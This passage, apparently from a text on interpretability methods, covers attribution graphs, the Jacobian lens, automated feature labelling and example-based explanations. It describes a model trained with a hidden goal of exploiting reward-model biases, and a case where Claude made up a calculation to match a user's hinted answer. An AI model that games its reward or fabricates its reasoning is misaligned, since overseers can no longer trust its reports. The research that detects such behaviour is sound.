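Step 4 is simple because the attention is fixed. The contribution of feature s to feature t is the activation of s multiplied by the weight of the connection, A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t), and the contributions to a feature add up to its value before the threshold. For example, if one feature has an activation of 2 and connects to a later feature with weight 1.5, and another has an activation of 1 and connects to the same feature with weight −1, their contributions add up to 3 − 1 = 2.

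Step 5 also has to count indirect influence. The researchers convert the contributions into shares, multiply the shares along each path and add up the results. If one feature supplies half of a second feature's input, and the second supplies 60 per cent of the output's input, the path has a strength of 0.3. With the standard settings, pruning removes about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes but only about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph accounted for. The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

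### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model gives the right answer, Austin. It could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

The graph contains both steps. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate features that the researchers label "say a capital", which make the name of a capital city more likely. The Texas and "say a capital" features then together activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which works alongside the two-step route.

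Because the graph describes the substitute model, Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's predictions on the original model. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "capital" features, the "say a capital" features weakened and the Texas features changed little. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model continued with something other than a capital.

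In the most specific test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The model gave California's capital, which suggests that later parts of the network read the state from these features and combined it with the request for a capital. A general push towards Californian words could have produced "Los Angeles" or "San Francisco" instead. The swap resembles activation patching, but it replaces only one labelled component of the activations. It also worked with some places that are not US states, though these sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

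Some of the agreement between the graph and the model's internal reactions is automatic, because the method holds the earlier layers at values that follow from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on the changed outputs. They also warn that the diagram is greatly simplified. One of the "Texas" features responds to law and government in Texas, which has little to do with this prompt. Another feature, near the end of the model, makes "Austin" *less* likely just when it is the likely next word, and they are not sure what the feature is for.

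### Three prompts in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter.

Part of what the graphs leave unexplained is in the error nodes, which influence later features, but nobody can say what they represent or where they came from. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude refused a request in scrambled spelling for password-stealing software. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had probably been trained on little text of this kind.

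The graph shows what information attention moved from one word to another, but not why it moved that information rather than something else, because the method fixes the attention patterns. For example, given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". The graph leaves out how the model found that word, which was by its position after "Aunt". Researchers had already worked out this step in much smaller models, so the newer method explains less here than the older ones.

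The gap matters more when the difficult part of the computation happens in attention. Given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose (B), 1945. According to the graph, it answered "B" because of a feature that responds to text after "(b)". The graph doesn't show how the model picked 1945 over 1776 and 1865.

In another case, the researchers asked Claude for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked out a final answer of 4 by hand. The graph shows the model working backwards from this hint, dividing 4 by 5 to get a "cosine" of 0.8. The graph revealed that a calculation that looked genuine in the model's written reasoning was made up, but it could not show why the model had used the hint.

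Finally, a graph includes only active features, but inactive ones sometimes matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names switch them off. To explain why the model invents a fact about someone it has no information on, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features stayed off, but the graph omits them by default. Researchers who already suspect that something is missing can find these features by comparing the prompt with a similar one that activates them.

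### Features at the wrong level of detail

The features themselves may also be poor units of explanation. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each candidate covered only some of the prompts, and features became narrower as the transcoder got larger, a problem known as feature splitting. A smaller transcoder would have broader features but capture less of the model.

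Feature absorption is a related effect, in which a specific feature responds in place of a general one. For example, a feature might respond to every US city except New York and Los Angeles, because those two have their own features. Someone who used it to detect mentions of US cities would miss the two largest.

Both problems help explain why simple probes have often outperformed sparse autoencoders on detection tasks. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, using labelled examples of one property. It can combine everything in the activations that helps detect this property, including whatever the autoencoder split up or left out. Interpretability methods have also been disappointing for controlling models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark called AxBench, on which prompting and further training often steered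 language models better than these methods did.

These comparisons cover tasks where people already know what they want to detect or change. A probe needs labelled examples of the property it detects, so it would not have revealed a shortcut from Dallas to Austin to someone who had not thought to look for one. Much of the point of a mechanistic explanation is to find candidate mechanisms nobody has thought of. Still, if a feature misses half the cases its label suggests, any explanation that uses the label is wrong about those cases.

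### Explaining a substitute

A more basic objection is that an attribution graph explains the transcoder instead of the language model. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a transcoder is a different kind of function from the network it imitates. This makes it hard to relate the explanation to the network's parameters, work out how to edit them, or predict how the network will behave on unfamiliar inputs. They developed their parameter decomposition partly to avoid this problem, though so far they have applied it to a much smaller model.

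Ameisen and colleagues accept that even a transcoder with no error on its training text could have learned a different function from the model's that happens to agree with it there. They give a likely example of such a mismatch. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer reveal features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder merges the repeated Copenhagen features into features in the first layer. Its graph is easier to read but leaves out this back-and-forth, which the model itself may use.

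Their main reply is to test the claims on the original model, as in the swap from Texas to California. They also tested pairs of features more systematically. The influence predicted by the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the model, where 1 would mean that the predicted order was entirely correct. When they disturbed the corrected substitute and the model in the same way, the two reacted fairly similarly one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

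The swap supports the claim that the model itself uses a representation of Texas to get to Austin, whatever the transcoder is like. The objection is stronger against claims about the exact strengths of a long chain of connections, because those strengths mostly describe the substitute.

### When the translation does the work

Causal abstraction is the theory behind testing by intervention. Researchers start with a simple algorithm, for example "find the state, then find its capital", and try to match its variables, such as the state, to some of the model's activations. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the model if changing a variable always has the same result as making the corresponding change in the model. If changing the state to California makes the algorithm output Sacramento, changing the matching activations should make the model output Sacramento too.

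The theory does not by itself limit how complicated the translation can be. For example, a layer might contain only a copy of the prompt, because the model has not yet worked out the state. A translation that included a complete atlas could still convert "Dallas" into "Texas". To change the state to California, the same translation could replace "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the copy, and the model would eventually answer "Sacramento". The layer would pass the test even though the translation supplied all the geographical knowledge.

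Lan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that causal abstraction can become too permissive to be informative. Lan and colleagues conclude that anyone checking a mechanistic explanation should also examine the assumptions that give it meaning. One possible assumption is that the translation must be simple, such as reading a single direction in the activations, which rules out an atlas. Researchers then have to defend the claim that networks store variables in this simple form. If the claim is false for some variable, they will wrongly conclude that the model does not use it.

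This problem differs from the one Méloux and colleagues found, in which many explanations fit one exclusive-or network. The two can occur together, because a looser translation lets more explanations pass.

### Partial explanations for particular jobs

Orgad and colleagues propose judging a mechanistic explanation of a large model by whether it leads someone to make a better decision than they would have made without it. Even with these gaps, a partial explanation can meet this standard. It might, for example, rule out one suspected cause of an error or identify which part of a model to change.

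They criticise their own field by this standard. Many studies use small models and simplified tasks, and much of the work on language models is about a single next token, while users get answers hundreds of tokens long. A finding such as "layers 7 and 9 interact" gives a developer little to act on. They recommend that researchers name a problem and an audience, test the proposed remedy themselves, and compare it with simpler methods such as prompting.

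Lindsey and colleagues describe a case that comes close to this ideal. Another team had trained a model with a hidden goal of exploiting known biases of reward models (programs that score a language model's answers during training). One supposed bias was that reward models gave higher scores to answers on legal topics that tell people to call the emergency services. When asked about top law schools, the model listed them and then often urged the user to call 911 or to vote.

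Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represented these biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. When they inhibited this feature and related ones, the share of answers about law schools that mentioned 911 fell from 42 to 6 per cent, and the share that mentioned voting fell from 56 per cent to zero.

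The explanation was useful even though it did not cover everything about the model. But the researchers already knew about the hidden goal, which made the search much easier than it would be in a real investigation. The same features played only a small part in another of the model's habits, recommending chocolate as a soup ingredient. The model had learned this habit more directly, through connections from ordinary cooking features.

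### Words in the middle of newer models

By 2026, researchers at Anthropic could repeat the Dallas experiment on many prompts and on newer models with a tool that needed far fewer resources. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, all from late 2025.

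Their Jacobian lens works out which words an activation in the middle of a model tends to make the model produce. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here record how a tiny change to the activation h_ℓ at layer ℓ would change the final layer, at the same position in the text and at every later one. The researchers average these tables over 1,000 texts to get a single matrix J_ℓ for each layer. They then apply the model's own last step, which turns final activations into word probabilities:

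lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the activations, W gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which are used to rank the tokens. Averaging identifies which tokens an activation generally disposes the model to output, now or later, rather than just its effect in one particular text.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. In similar swaps on 50 factual prompts with one unstated intermediate step, the answer changed as predicted in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on each of the two larger models.

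The spider direction might partly encode the answer "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly, without an intermediate step. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the concept before computing the answer.

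The directions that the lens finds make up what the paper calls the J-space, and only about 25 of them are meaningfully active at any one point. They account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations, yet they seem to matter far more than that for multi-step reasoning. In a further test with 90 prompts, the researchers built representations of the intermediate concepts without the lens and split them into a part inside the J-space and a larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the outside part. The latter figure fell to 6 per cent when the researchers also held the relevant part of the J-space fixed.

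Much of what a model does does not require the J-space. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model processed a Spanish passage, and asked it to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Anthropic's summary of the work states that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" without the J-space. The paper makes the more modest claim that the model struggles with more complex forms of internal reasoning.

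The paper's title compares the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available throughout the brain, but the experiments do not depend on this comparison.

### Variables without the algorithm

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on these results, and *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues) contains their responses. One is by Neel Nanda, who led the work on the clock network and now heads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude because, as Orgad and colleagues note, most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's weights and activations.

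Nanda finds the evidence for intermediate steps convincing overall, but considers an alternative. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" and arrive at Paris without first identifying France. In that case, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well. They did not in Gurnee and colleagues' results for Claude, but they did for some prompts on Qwen. Some answers that appear to take two steps may therefore be produced in another way.

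He expects the lens to help suggest hypotheses when a model behaves strangely, but also to miss things and raise false alarms. For instance, it can only show concepts that correspond to a single token. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced one country, month, animal or number with another in prompts that asked questions about it, 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, and 101 did at double strength. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Either the model handles small numbers elsewhere, or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

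Butlin and his co-authors point out in another commentary that nobody has yet explained how information gets into the J-space. The lens also does not identify what happens in the other 90 per cent or more of the activations.

Nanda also distinguishes between finding a model's variables and finding its algorithm, and the lens finds only the variables. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answers 49, and the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. This is good evidence about the order in which the model does the arithmetic, but it does not show how the model doubles 21. Researchers can explain that kind of step in detail for the clock network, and in part for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For most of what current language models do, they have at best a list of variables, and for much of it they don't have a list.

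## Describing an internal part by the inputs that activate it

Researchers gave the "Texas" features in the diagram of the Dallas prompt their name, which doesn't appear in the model. They name most features by looking at the inputs that activate them, so a mechanistic explanation of a large network usually depends on examples, even if the finished account doesn't mention any. Explanations built from parameters usually depend on examples too. Bushnaq and colleagues call their pieces interpretable partly because of the texts on which the pieces are active. The clock network is a rare exception, because formulas describe what most of its units compute.

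Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, gives two labels for one feature of GPT-2 small. One language model described it as "legal terms or concepts", and another as repeated mentions of the word "legal". Both descriptions could fit the texts that the models saw, but they imply different activations on other texts. For example, "The judge dismissed the appeal" contains legal terms but not the word "legal", while "It was a legal tackle" uses the word to describe a football tackle.

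### From examples to a label

To label a part by hand, researchers do roughly the following:

1. Run the network on a large collection of inputs and record how active the part is on each. Neuronpedia's page for the "legal" feature lists 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, about three million tokens in all.
2. Rank the inputs by activation.
3. Read the top ones, along with samples from the rest of the range.
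4. Write a label that fits the inputs on which the part is active and excludes the others.
5. Use the label to predict activations on new inputs, and compare the predictions with the real values.

The counting network for exclusive-or shows why step 3 includes the rest of the range. Its units are h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and both are most active on the input (1, 1). Someone who saw only this top example would label both units "both inputs are 1". That label is right for h2, but h1 counts the ones, so it is also active on (1, 0) and (0, 1), at half its maximum.

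New inputs are most useful in step 5 when rival labels lead to different predictions about them. The football sentence would help distinguish between rival labels for the "legal" feature, much as artificial curves did for the curve detectors in InceptionV1.

### Labels written and tested by language models

Reading examples by hand takes too long for a large model. Even in a small one, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* describes splitting a single layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. As *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the method, GPT-4 saw five excerpts of 64 tokens that strongly activated a neuron, and wrote a label. GPT-4 then received only the label and predicted the neuron's activation on every token of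 other texts. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here a is the actual activation of a token, p is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Doubling every prediction would not change the score.

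Suppose the "legal" feature responds only to the word "legal", and the test sentence is "The judge gave free legal advice". The activations for the six words are 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0. A model given the narrower label would predict exactly these values and score 1. A model given the label "legal terms or concepts" might also predict 10 for "judge", which would lower the score to 0.63. Both labels would score 1 on a sentence whose only legal term is "legal", so the score depends on the test sentences as well as the label.

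Early scores were low. OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and only about 1,000 of the labels scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised each label based on how strongly they activated the neuron.

Researchers now mostly label the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons, and they have added simpler tests of the labels. In detection, a language model is given the label and predicts which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given texts with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens fit the label. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored labels for Pythia-160M, a small research model. The average correlation ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four text collections. The average detection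 score was between 0.655 and 0.688, which means the scoring model ranked a text that activates the feature above one that doesn't about two times in three, compared with half the time for guessing.

Some researchers skip the prediction. *ScopeSAE* (2026) used GPT-4o to read the top examples for each of 100 randomly chosen features and return a description and a score together. The researchers checked GPT-4o's judgements against those of human annotators. But a score based on those same examples cannot show whether the description holds for new text.

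### What moves the scores

Researchers use these scores to compare ways of extracting features, which makes sense only if the scores depend mainly on the features. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the scores depend more on how one runs the test. For the correlation score on Pythia-160M, the random draw of examples accounted for 59 per cent of the variation, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7 per cent. The averages hid much of this instability. For most of the scores, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as they would by chance.

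A feature's score may rightly differ between collections of text, for instance if the feature responds to something common in program code and rare in novels. But the scores also differed between two collections of general web text. Van der Ben and colleagues propose running a stability check before attributing a difference in scores to the features. They also propose a checklist of settings to report.

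It may even be possible to score well without using the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The site had cut its active examples to 17 tokens around the point of highest activation, so the peak was exactly in the middle in 91 per cent of them. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked was right 97.9 per cent of the time (averaged over active and inactive examples), compared with 83.8 per cent for the language models that were given the labels.

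Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code. If the marks on the inactive examples were placed randomly, the rule would still be right 88 per cent of the time, but it would beat the language models in only about half the tests. The models didn't seem to use the rule, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. They may well have judged the labels properly, but a high score on this test is weak evidence that they did.

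Bills and colleagues' benchmark has a similar weakness, because its files list the most activating excerpts first. On 400 neurons, a rule that simply predicts activity throughout the first five excerpts gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the labels. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, which somewhat inflates its score.

Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score a rule can get without the label. Another check is to shuffle the labels among the features. On excerpts cut at random points, a commercial model reached a correlation of 0.331 using the real labels and 0.013 using shuffled ones. The real labels therefore carried information about the features, although they left most of the variation in activation unpredicted.

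### When the theme comes from the dataset

A clear theme among the top examples can come from the dataset instead of the network. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked sentences by how strongly they activated neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described events such as a Battle of Britain air raid. The top sentences from novels were about people taking out objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who used only one of these datasets could have written a convincing label for the neuron.

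To find out how common this is, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained either the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a random mixture of all the neurons), or sentences chosen at random. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences had been chosen at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets judged | Both annotators found a pattern |
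|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random selection | 29 | 14% |

The random directions had themes as often as the neurons did, so a theme is poor evidence that the network uses a particular neuron or direction to represent something. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of the effect to BERT giving similar sentences similar activations, which means that the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to have something in common. Each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, so the sentences furthest out in a given direction differ between datasets. Annotators may also see patterns that aren't there.

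The remedy is to test a label on several datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues tracked how often common words appeared as a neuron's activation increased. In each of their four datasets, the frequency rose or fell steadily for 23 to 30 per cent of word-neuron pairs, but only 1.9 per cent of pairs showed this pattern in all four. Some directions seem to keep their meaning across datasets, but far fewer than a single dataset would suggest.

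The experiment used BERT's neurons and random directions. It did not test features from a sparse autoencoder, which may be less prone to the illusion, but the differing results from two collections of web text are a reason to check them anyway.

### When a part is active and what it does

A label that correctly predicts when a part is active may not reveal what the part does. If h2 in the counting network had an outgoing weight of +2 instead of −2, it would have the same top example and the same label but raise the output instead of lowering it. The feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that suppresses "Austin" is a similar case.

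*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) separates two ways to read a neuron's label. One is that the neuron is active on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. The other is that the neuron plays a causal role in how the model handles the concept, which one can test only by intervening. Even the most confident of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind the labels suggested.

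Part of the problem may be the choice to study individual neurons, a possibility the paper discusses. If a model spreads a concept over many neurons, changing one of them may have little effect even when its label is right. Changing features can have more effect, as the swap from Texas to California showed. That swap is evidence for the label "Texas" that a list of sentences about Texas could not provide. Researchers can also name a part for its effect on the output, as they did with the "say a capital" features.

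### Images made to activate a unit

For image networks, researchers can produce an example instead of searching for one. Feature visualisation starts with an image of random noise and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation. It then adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times:

new image = old image + step size × (change in activation per change in each pixel)

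Optimising an input to activate a unit resembles training, except that the parameters stay fixed and the input changes. The resulting images tend to look like noise, so researchers add constraints that favour more natural ones. These constraints make the images easier to interpret but may also hide some of what the unit responds to.

The main argument for synthetic images is that photographs combine several possible causes of a unit's activation. Dogs' eyes usually appear in dogs' faces, so the photographs that activate a unit most may not show whether it responds to the eyes or the face. An optimised image could in principle contain only the eyes.

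Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether synthetic images help people predict the behaviour of units in InceptionV1. Ten participants saw either synthetic images or photographs that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Participants were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Without reference images, they did little better than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

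In a second experiment, 23 participants again did better with photographs than with synthetic images, and there was no significant difference between experts and laypeople. With only one reference image instead of nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones, accuracy fell to about 65 per cent for synthetic images and 73 per cent for photographs.

Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the aim is to explain how units behave on natural inputs. But the test images were ones that activated the unit either very strongly or very weakly, so participants could succeed by noticing a general resemblance without knowing which part of the picture mattered.

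*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) therefore tested the supposed advantage of synthetic images directly. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. The researchers recruited 323 people online and analysed data from the 250 who passed quality checks.

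With synthetic images for reference, participants were right 67 per cent of the time. They scored 66 to 67 per cent with photographs, partly blurred photographs or a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and 60 per cent with no reference images. Always choosing the copy that left the main object more visible, which requires no knowledge of the unit, would have scored about 63 per cent. Two of the researchers also did the task and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants.

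The two studies used different tasks, so the lower accuracy in the later one does not mean the images had become less useful. Both kinds of examples helped people recognise what a unit responds to, but were much less helpful for working out which part of a picture caused the response. Results also varied greatly from unit to unit, and Zimmermann and colleagues tested only squares of one size. Covering parts of the image and measuring the activation is a more reliable way to support a claim about causes than asking someone to infer the cause from a gallery of examples.

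### Visualisations that show something else

A network's builder can also manipulate the synthetic images it produces, which matters most to people who check networks that others have built. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered image classifiers so that the visualisations showed unrelated pictures, while the networks classified photographs almost as before. Accuracy fell from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent in one network and did not change in another.

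Visualisations can mislead even when nobody has tampered with the network. If a synthetic "cat" image explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues checked this in an unaltered InceptionV1. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the visualisations were about as different from photographs of their own class as photographs of unrelated classes were. The resemblance increased only in later layers. The researchers recommend this check for any new visualisation method, though passing it would not prove that the method is reliable.

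They also prove that knowing which inputs give a function its highest and lowest values reveals little about the rest of the function, unless one already knows a lot about it. In the counting network, for example, h1 and 2 × h2 both reach their highest value, 2, at (1, 1) and their lowest value, 0, at (0, 0), so a better picture of the maximum would not distinguish them. But at (1, 0), h1 is 1 and 2 × h2 is 0.

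Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using feature visualisation to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining it with samples from a dataset. Even this combination may fail against someone who wants to deceive, since other researchers have shown that the samples can be manipulated too.

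## Similar cases, prototypes and counterfactual inputs

Examples can also explain a decision on their own, without being used to label part of the network. In *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, Kasirzadeh (2021) imagines a hiring algorithm that rejects one applicant, Nora, while another, Aron, is hired with a very similar CV but a longer stay in his previous job. The comparison gives Nora a plausible reason for her rejection without mentioning any weights. The quality of that reason depends on how someone chose Aron from the other applicants.

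### The nearest past case

To find cases similar to a new input, a developer runs the network on that input and on a store of past inputs, usually the training data, and records the activations at one layer. The developer then uses a measure of distance to find the past inputs whose activations are closest to those of the new one. This shows which past inputs the network represents most like the new one, but only at that layer.

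A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the training examples most similar to the input and predicts from their labels. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) points out that these neighbours therefore reveal which data drive a prediction. An ordinary neural network doesn't look up similar examples to make a prediction, so the developer has to find them afterwards, and a close neighbour need not have had any special influence on training.

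The first loan network, whose unit A responds to high debts and unit B to more than three missed payments, shows how much the choice of layer matters. The refused applicant had a debt share of 0.6 and two missed payments. Here are three invented past applicants and their straight-line distances from her:

| Past applicant | Debt share, missed payments | Decision | Distance in inputs | Distance in hidden units | Difference in score |
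|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.35, 2 | Loan | 0.25 | 2 | 2 |
| Omar | 0.6, 0 | Refused | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ruth | 0.3, 4 | Refused | 2.02 | 2.24 | 0 |

Ines is by far the most similar by inputs, but she got the loan. Omar and Ruth are equally similar by score, although the bank refused Omar for his debts and Ruth for her missed payments. Only comparing the hidden units identifies the person the bank refused for the same reason. We can see this because we know what the two units measure, which is rarely true of a large network.

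Two layers of the same language model can give entirely different nearest neighbours for the same text. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, took 2,048 texts from the web and looked for the ten that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B represents most like an article about ice climbing. At layer 10, the neighbours included a piece about Donald Trump and a quiz about a baking programme, and many of them end by inviting the reader to follow someone on Twitter. At layer 30, all ten neighbours were different and had no obvious common theme.

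Layers at corresponding depths of Google's Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten neighbours in the first case and six in the second, so the lists were not random. Wolfram and Schein found the same pattern across 24 models, but they don't claim to know why particular texts are close together. They used the activations at the last token of each text, which may be why the endings had so much influence.

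*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) defines a measure of such disagreement, the neighbourhood overlap. It is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours that two layers share, averaged over all inputs. For the climbing article alone, the overlap between layers 10 and 30 is 0.

### Which distance?

The distance can mislead even at a sensible layer. In the language models studied in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), one to five dimensions accounted for most of the variation in similarity between tokens. Removing a single dimension often completely changed which pairs counted as similar, yet these dimensions did not drive the models' behaviour. Two texts can therefore look alike because of numbers that hardly affect the output. Putting all the dimensions on a common scale before comparing them reduces the problem.

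*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) tested 14 measures of similarity on images, text and tables. In one test, the researchers ranked the training examples by similarity twice, once using a trained network and once using a network with random parameters. A measure fails if the two rankings are much the same, because it does not reflect what the network has learned. Distances between raw inputs always fail because they don't use the network, and measures that pooled all the hidden layers failed on some datasets. Straight-line distance and cosine (which compares only the directions of two lists of activations) passed when applied to the last hidden layer.

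Another test measured how often the most similar training example belonged to the class the network had predicted. In the last hidden layer, the rate was 88 per cent with straight-line distance and 89 per cent with cosine, but only 58 per cent with the dot product, which multiplies matching activations and adds up the results. The dot product favours examples with large activations. For a new input with activations (1, 0), an identical example scores 1, while an example with activations (2, 10) scores 2, although it points in a very different direction.

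The best measure on the class test, at 99.6 per cent, compares gradients. It counts two examples as similar if they would push the network's parameters in the same direction during training. The calculation uses the examples' labels, which helps on a test about labels. Hanawa and colleagues also present the class test as a check on plausibility, not faithfulness. If a network represents a photograph of a cat most like one of a dog, a measure that returns another cat will be more convincing but will hide how the network represents the photograph.

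### Typical cases and the ones they miss

A few typical cases, or prototypes, quickly show what the refused applicants are like as a group, but they leave out anyone unusual. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) therefore adds "criticisms", which are cases that the prototypes represent badly.

Their method needs a set of cases and a similarity k(x, y), which is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. As Jitkrittum (2017) sets out in slides on the paper, it looks for the set S of m prototypes, out of n cases, with the highest value of:

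J(S) = 2/(n × m) × Σ k(case, prototype) − 1/m² × Σ k(prototype, prototype)

The first sum runs over every pairing of a case with a prototype and rewards prototypes that resemble many cases. The second runs over every pairing of prototypes, including each with itself, and penalises prototypes that resemble one another. Trying every set would take too long, so the method adds one prototype at a time, always the one that gives the highest J. Under certain conditions on the similarities, the resulting J is at least 63 per cent of the best possible value.

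Suppose a bank refused ten people. Four were deep in debt, four had missed many payments, and two had just arrived from abroad and had no credit history. Let the similarity between two people be 1 if they are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The method might start with someone in debt, which gives J = −0.2. Adding a second person in debt would leave J at −0.2, adding a newcomer would raise it to 0.1, and adding someone with missed payments would raise it to 0.3. So the two prototypes are a person in debt and a person with missed payments.

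To find criticisms, the method compares each case's average similarity to all the cases with its average similarity to the prototypes. The difference is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 for the newcomers and 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 for everybody else. The method picks the cases with the largest differences, positive or negative, so here it picks a newcomer. A further term favours criticisms that differ from one another.

Kim and colleagues applied this to photographs of two breeds of dog. The criticisms included dogs in costumes and a black-and-white picture. A pilot study with four people suggested that criticisms help, but it was far too small to be conclusive. *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017) later introduced ProtoDash, a faster method that also gives each prototype a weight.

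The method summarises a dataset and explains a network only indirectly. A developer can apply it to the cases a network put in one class and compare them by the network's activations, but the result then depends again on the choice of layer and distance. The network may also not rely on the features that are typical of a class. If all the friendly tanks in a collection of photographs stood under cloudy skies, a typical photograph would show a tank and clouds, and the viewer would have to guess which the network used.

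### Networks that classify by prototype

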